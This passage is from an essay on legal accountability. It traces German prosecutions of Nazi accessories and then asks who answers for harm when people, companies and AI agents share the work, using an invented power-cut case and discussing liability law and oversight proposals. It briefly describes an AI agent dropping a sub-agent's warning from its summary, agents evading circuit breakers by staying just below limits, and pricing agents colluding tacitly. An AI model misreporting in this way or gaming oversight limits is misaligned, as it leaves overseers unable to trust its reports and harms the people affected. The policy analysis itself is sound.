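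Meanwhile, a 1968 act that looked like a technical measure on minor offences had protected many desk officials. It reduced the penalty for accessories to murder who did not personally share the killer's base motives, such as racial hatred, which brought them under a time limit that had already expired. A large investigation into the SS security headquarters, to which Eichmann's department had belonged, mostly collapsed. Historians still disagree about whether the officials who drafted the act intended this. A Berlin court could still convict Fritz Wöhrn in 1971 because survivors had seen how he treated Jews, but a colleague who had signed similar papers without showing hatred was much less likely to be convicted.

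Prosecutors could still charge accessories who knew that the killing was cruel or treacherous. In 2011 a Munich court convicted John Demjanjuk, a former guard at the Sobibor extermination camp, as an accessory to more than 28,000 murders. The court had no evidence that he had killed anyone himself, but Sobibor existed only to kill people, so every guard had helped with the killing and must have known it. Demjanjuk was a captured Soviet soldier whom the SS had recruited, and the court held that he could have tried to escape, as some other guards did. He died before the Federal Court of Justice could hear his appeal.

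The Federal Court of Justice first upheld a conviction of this kind in 2016. Oskar Gröning had counted money taken from the victims at Auschwitz and guarded their luggage when they arrived. A lower court had convicted him as an accessory to 300,000 murders. The federal judges reasoned that the leadership could order the rapid murder of Hungary's Jews because it had an organised staff that would carry out such orders, and that Gröning had knowingly been part of that staff.

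Irmgard Furchner was secretary to the commandant of Stutthof, a concentration camp near Danzig, from 1943 to 1945, when she was 18 and 19. In December 2022 a court in Itzehoe gave her a two-year suspended sentence as an accessory to 10,505 murders and five attempted murders. Stutthof was not purely an extermination camp, so the judges could not infer from its purpose alone that she knew about the killings. They looked at the letters that passed through her office, and some of the judges visited the site to check what she could have seen from the office.

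Furchner's lawyers argued that she had done ordinary secretarial work. The Federal Court of Justice rejected this argument in August 2024. Under German law, ordinary work can become criminal help if the person doing it knows that the one she is helping is set on committing a crime. Furchner knew this of the men who ran the killing, and she continued to work reliably as their secretary. Prosecutors had to show that her work had supported the murders, but not that fewer people would have died without it.

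These rulings came too late for most of the people they might have covered. Furchner was 97 when the court convicted her, and nearly all her superiors were dead. The courts had also failed to convict people outside the camps who had far more influence. Albert Ganzenmüller, the senior transport official who helped Himmler's staff get trains for the deportations, went on trial in 1973, but the case ended without a verdict after he had a heart attack.

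Even under the new approach, cases against railway staff would have been harder to prosecute than Furchner's, because the railways spent most of the war moving soldiers, coal and ordinary passengers. A clerk who timetabled one deportation train among hundreds of other trains would have a fair defence unless a prosecutor could show that he knew what would happen to the people on it.

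## Accountability when people, companies and AI agents each do a part

A prosecutor could ask the railway clerk who drew up a timetable what he knew about the people on the train. When a program draws up the timetable, the prosecutor has to question the people who built, sold and used the program, and perhaps none of them knows why it did what it did.

### Four barriers to accountability

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) that as people handed more of their important work to computers, more harm would occur for which nobody answered. She identified four barriers to accountability:

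- **Many hands:** Companies build software in teams, use parts that other companies wrote, and run it on hardware from yet another company.
- **Bugs:** Programmers treat errors as a natural hazard that nobody could have prevented.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** People blame the machine and look no further, although this makes about as much sense as blaming the bullet in a shooting.
- **Ownership without liability:** Software companies claim the rights of owners, but their terms of use disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

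Nissenbaum returned to this list in a 2022 paper with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which argues that machine learning has raised the barriers to accountability. A company now often starts from a model that another company trained and many hands have already shaped. Expected errors are also harder to distinguish from careless ones. In one of the paper's examples, a program that detects skin cancer has an expected accuracy of 94 per cent, so it will misdiagnose about 60 patients in every 1,000. Its developers can describe any of these cases as an expected error, but some may have a cause that a careful developer would have removed, such as too few training photographs of dark skin.

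Companies still disclaim responsibility too. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes.

Cooper and colleagues attribute these barriers to the way companies produce and sell software, and to the mystique that surrounds computers, rather than to anything inherent in software. They regard tracing a harm through reused components as a technical problem that engineers can solve. Some excuses also stop working over time, because once a tool can find a certain kind of bug, a programmer who does not use it starts to look negligent.

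### Machines that their makers cannot predict

People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that a machine that keeps learning can behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted, even in principle, and that nobody can then be morally responsible or liable for its behaviour. He thought society would have to either accept this responsibility gap or stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

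*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) extends the argument to AI agents that hire people. On the website RentAHuman, one agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30. Someone who accepts such a job might unknowingly carry out one step of a crime. The agent's user may not have asked for the crime, its developer may not have foreseen it, and the agent itself is not a legal person.

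The main reply is that most of these gaps result from choices about whom to hold liable. A legislature can make zoos pay for any harm their tigers cause, even though a zoo cannot predict the day on which a tiger will attack someone. A 1985 European directive had already made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, so Matthias's claim about liability was too strong even when he wrote it.

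His claim about moral responsibility is harder to dismiss. A developer who releases a machine knowing it may behave unpredictably is responsible for taking that risk, even if nobody foresaw the particular accident. But if the risk was small and the developer took every reasonable precaution, nobody may deserve much blame, and paying the victim doesn't change that. A court or regulator can still make the developer explain what happened.

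### Blaming the nearest person

If lawmakers don't decide who is accountable for a machine, the public may blame the person closest to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", an operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

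One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to pilots who had mostly flown highly automated aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane lost lift. The stall warning went silent when the nose was extremely high, because the computer rejected the reading as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

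American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, and some mentioned only near the end that Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor because of icing. The rules for approving autopilots also encouraged blaming the pilots. Under these rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so any failure to recover after that counts as the pilot's.

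Elish also discusses an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software did not recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators found that the driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but the objection is that prosecutors charged no one else.

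Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press reports blamed the manufacturer. The operators had seen an error message suggesting that the machine had given no dose, and investigators had traced the fault to the software before the story became widely known. Elish suggests that operators are most at risk of blame right after a well-publicised accident, especially if they could see that something was wrong. This is plausible, but her evidence is a few famous accidents rather than a representative sample.

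### A power cut that injured someone

An invented case shows how these problems combine. An electricity company uses AI agents to plan power cuts for repairs. Its coordinating agent, which the company built on a large developer's model, chooses the streets and times. Before each cut, this agent has a sub-agent, rented from a software firm, list the customers on those streets who depend on electrical medical equipment. Staff then phone these customers and lend them batteries. The sub-agent lists only customers whose details someone has confirmed within the past year, because older records are often wrong.

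It finds no confirmed records for one street and notes that it left out 14 unconfirmed ones. The coordinating agent shortens this to "no medical customers affected". A human reads the summary and approves the cut. One of the 14 records was correct. The cut stops a woman's oxygen machine, her spare cylinder runs out, and she suffers a lasting injury.

| Participant | Information it had | How it could have prevented the injury | What it would have to record |
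|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | In tests, the model dropped warnings from 3% of its summaries | Fix the model, or warn customers clearly | The test results, and which customers it told |
| Electricity company | It had stopped confirming medical records every year, to save money | Resume the yearly checks, or phone everyone on the old records | Who stopped the checks, and who connected the two agents |
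| Coordinating agent | The sub-agent's full reply, including the note | Pass on the note, or delay the cut | The reply it received and the summary it wrote |
| Sub-agent | The 14 unconfirmed records, but not what its answer was for | List the 14 customers as unconfirmed | The request, the filter it used and what it left out |
| Human approver | The summary | Refuse, or ask for the full file | What her screen showed, and how long she had to read it |

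Any of the five could have prevented the injury, so by the but-for test all five caused it, including two programs that nobody can sensibly punish. The approver knew the least, but her name is on the approval. She handles 300 requests in an eight-hour shift, or 96 seconds each, but checking one properly means reading the full file, which takes ten minutes. She could have stopped this cut only if she had happened to pick its file to read in full.

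### An owner for the combined outcome

The electricity company could make one manager responsible for both whether repairs finish on time and whether power cuts hurt people. A manager with both responsibilities would have had a reason to ask what happened to the unconfirmed records.

British banks have worked in a similar way since 2016, when regulators began to require a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. In 2023 a regulator fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620 for not properly supervising the supplier that moved the bank's customers to a new computer system. Many customers had been unable to reach their accounts. The case shows that one person can be held accountable for work another company did, but not that naming him in advance made the failure less likely.

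A manager named as the owner can also be blamed for harm she had no power to prevent, just as lower-paid staff can. To avoid this, the company would need to give her a budget for phone calls and the authority to postpone a repair, along with the responsibility.

### Logs that trace delegation

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, a digital identity that can be traced to a legally identified owner. The agents would record their decisions in a shared log that nobody could secretly change. Each entry would contain a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone altered an entry, its code would no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

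Such a log can reveal tampering, but it can't show that an entry was accurate or complete when it was written. It would preserve a false entry, such as "no medical customers affected", as securely as a true one.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes evidence that an organisation followed its procedure from evidence that lets someone reconstruct and judge a decision. A record that the approver clicked "yes" at 10:42 is the first kind. To find out what went wrong, an investigator needs to compare the sub-agent's note with the coordinating agent's summary. In Solozobov's own example, a bank's program gives a payment a risk score of 0.72 and lets it through because the limit for review is 0.75. Rerunning the program would reproduce the result but not show whether 0.75 was a sensible limit for that kind of payment.

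Solozobov also compares how well four kinds of system supply the six types of information that he thinks a decision record needs. Systems with fixed rules supply five of them by design, while groups of AI agents supply none completely, partly because the information is split among several companies. He used his own framework and did not measure real systems. The Hugging Face incident suggests a less bleak conclusion because outsiders could reconstruct much of it, but nearly all the records in that case belonged to one company.

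More records can also divide responsibility further, and a new record helps only if someone has to act on what it contains. After the accident, the electricity company might add a box marked "medical records checked", have a second employee confirm that the approver has ticked it, and have an auditor count the ticks. All three people would then have a new excuse, but still nobody would phone the 14 customers.

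### Stopping the work and raising objections

Tomašev and colleagues want authorised people to have the power to stop an agent and any work it has passed to others, which requires tracking every sub-task. They also propose circuit breakers, which automatically slow or halt agents when their activity passes a limit.

Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers, with mixed results. In January 2016 China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the day if a main share index fell by 7 per cent. It closed them twice in the first four trading days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the halt, and the regulator suspended it. AI agents might likewise adapt to a limit, for instance by staying just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping the exact triggers secret.

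No such trigger would have prevented the woman's injury, because nothing about the agents' activity was unusual. An automatic halt is better suited to a sudden rush of activity like the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping can also be dangerous if it leaves a repair half finished and a street without power.

Someone has to notice subtle mistakes and be able to report them safely. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their own errors in confidence to NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. NASA has received over two million reports. People will evidently admit mistakes when it is safe to do so, although we cannot tell from the number of reports how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

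The approver could use such a channel to say that 96 seconds is too short, but she could not report a note that she never saw. Agents could address this by holding each other accountable, as Cranefield and Oren propose. The coordinating agent would then have to ask why the answer was "none", and the sub-agent would have to explain its filter. This is still only a research programme, with no working system to judge. Objections like Sandra Palmen's memo at the Dutch tax service also do little good unless the recipient has to act on them or reply.

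### Paying without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a company has to pay for harm its product causes even if nobody was careless. This can make prevention cheaper than doing nothing. Suppose one power cut in a thousand injures someone, at a cost of €400,000, or an average of €400 per cut. Phoning everyone on the old records would prevent these injuries and cost €50 per cut. If victims have to prove carelessness and only one in ten succeeds, the company expects to pay €40 per cut, so it saves money by not phoning. Under strict liability, it expects to pay the full €400 per cut, so it makes the calls.

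The calculation assumes that the company knows the risk and can afford the damages. A small firm that would go bankrupt after paying €100,000 has much less reason to worry about damages above that amount. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents' owners to carry insurance, with higher premiums for riskier work. This might help, but insurers have little experience on which to base premiums for accidents that involve several agents.

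Strict liability also has to fall on someone who can reduce the risk. Krook would apply it to users and developers, and also to the people agents hire, at least for risks that are common knowledge. Extending it to hired workers seems a mistake, because they usually know less than anyone else about the overall plan and have the least money. The law would be holding them liable for harm they had little control over.

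### Treating a group of agents as a company

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues point out that the law already deals with groups in which no single member is fully responsible. It treats a company as one legal person that can owe damages. They suggest something similar for groups of AI agents. An injured person could then claim against the group without proving which agent made the mistake.

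A company, however, has money, directors and a registered address. The coordinating agent and the sub-agent had two different owners and worked together for only a few seconds. It is even less clear who belonged to the group that attacked Hugging Face, because agents joined and left from hour to hour.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents deposit money before they take on risky work, and lose it if they cause harm. But if the two agents had deposited €10,000 between them and the woman's injury cost €400,000, the deposit would cover 2.5 per cent of the cost. Companies could exploit this by giving their most dangerous work to groups with small deposits. A claim against the group is therefore useful only in addition to claims against the owners. Company law works similarly for employees, who can still be liable for wrongs they commit themselves.

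### Auditors and accident investigators

Audits can find a fault before it hurts anyone, but their reliability depends heavily on who pays for them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported figures just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to randomly chosen factories, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

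This is good evidence for having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. But smoke is easier to measure than the behaviour of AI agents, and an auditor who examined each company separately could have approved everyone involved in the power cut. The developer had measured its model's error rate, the sub-agent worked as its maker intended, and the electricity company had a human approver. To find the problem, an auditor would have had to run test cases through the whole chain.

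After a serious incident, METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation or at least review it closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For a deeper study, they could remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation might take months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. There would be many cases to investigate, since METR had already documented 44 incidents in a May 2026 report.

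The best precedent is aviation, where independent investigators examine crashes and American law keeps their conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes. Flying has become far safer over the decades, though better aircraft and training explain part of that. People who investigate AI incidents depend on companies for access, as the outsiders who studied the Hugging Face incident did.

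METR's proposal concentrates on misbehaving agents, their motives, and how training produced those motives. In the power cut, no agent tried to deceive anyone. An investigator would have to trace the causes from the developer's tests to the electricity company's budget, which would require legal power over three companies.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. For high-risk systems, the provider must manage risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise the system and keep the logs. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, as Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* notes. Developers of general-purpose models have had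 separate duties since August 2025, and those with the most advanced models must also test them and reduce serious risks.

An opinion article in Social Europe argues that the Act repeats the mistake of regulators before the 2008 financial crisis, who examined individual banks and missed the danger to the whole system. This is mostly right. The Act does require high-risk systems to cope with errors that arise from their interaction with other systems, but each provider has this duty only for its own product, and nobody has to test the combination. The electricity company might also argue that planning repairs is not a safety function, in which case its system would not count as high-risk. A company that breaks the Act can be fined, but the fine does not compensate the victim.

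The revised Product Liability Directive would help the injured woman more, if the products came onto the market or into use after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). She would have to prove that a product was defective and injured her, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the companies to hand over evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses.

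The directive also requires a court to consider a product's ability to keep learning and the risks of connecting it to other products, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains. If more than one company is liable for the same damage, the directive lets the victim claim the whole amount from any of them. The woman could therefore sue the electricity company, which made the coordinating agent for its own use, and leave it to recover a share from the others.

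Companies have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states can limit this defence. A small part of Matthias's gap therefore remains. The defence would not help the model's developer in this case, because its own tests had revealed the problem.

The directive has larger gaps too. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) or damage to private property or data. A shop whose frozen food spoiled in the same power cut would get nothing under it. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it would do little for people in the position of the Robodebt victims or the Dutch parents. EU countries must also write it into national law, and Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December 2026, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability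 Directive* (2026).

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have covered some of the remaining cases. It would have helped people who still had to prove fault, by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. Such claims now depend on national law. Italy introduced its own presumption of causation in September 2026, along with a right to claim directly from a company's insurer. In October, members of the European Parliament were divided over whether to bring back EU-wide rules, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product.

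Illinois has a law on AI audits. Audits can prevent harm that liability law only compensates for afterwards. But they will catch an error like the one that caused the power cut only if the auditor examines the systems together.

Small losses spread over many people are the hardest harms for any of these laws to address. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating with each other. If the agents of a dozen electricity sellers did this, every household might pay a few euros too much each month. Nobody would be injured, each program might pass its own audit, and no customer would lose enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.
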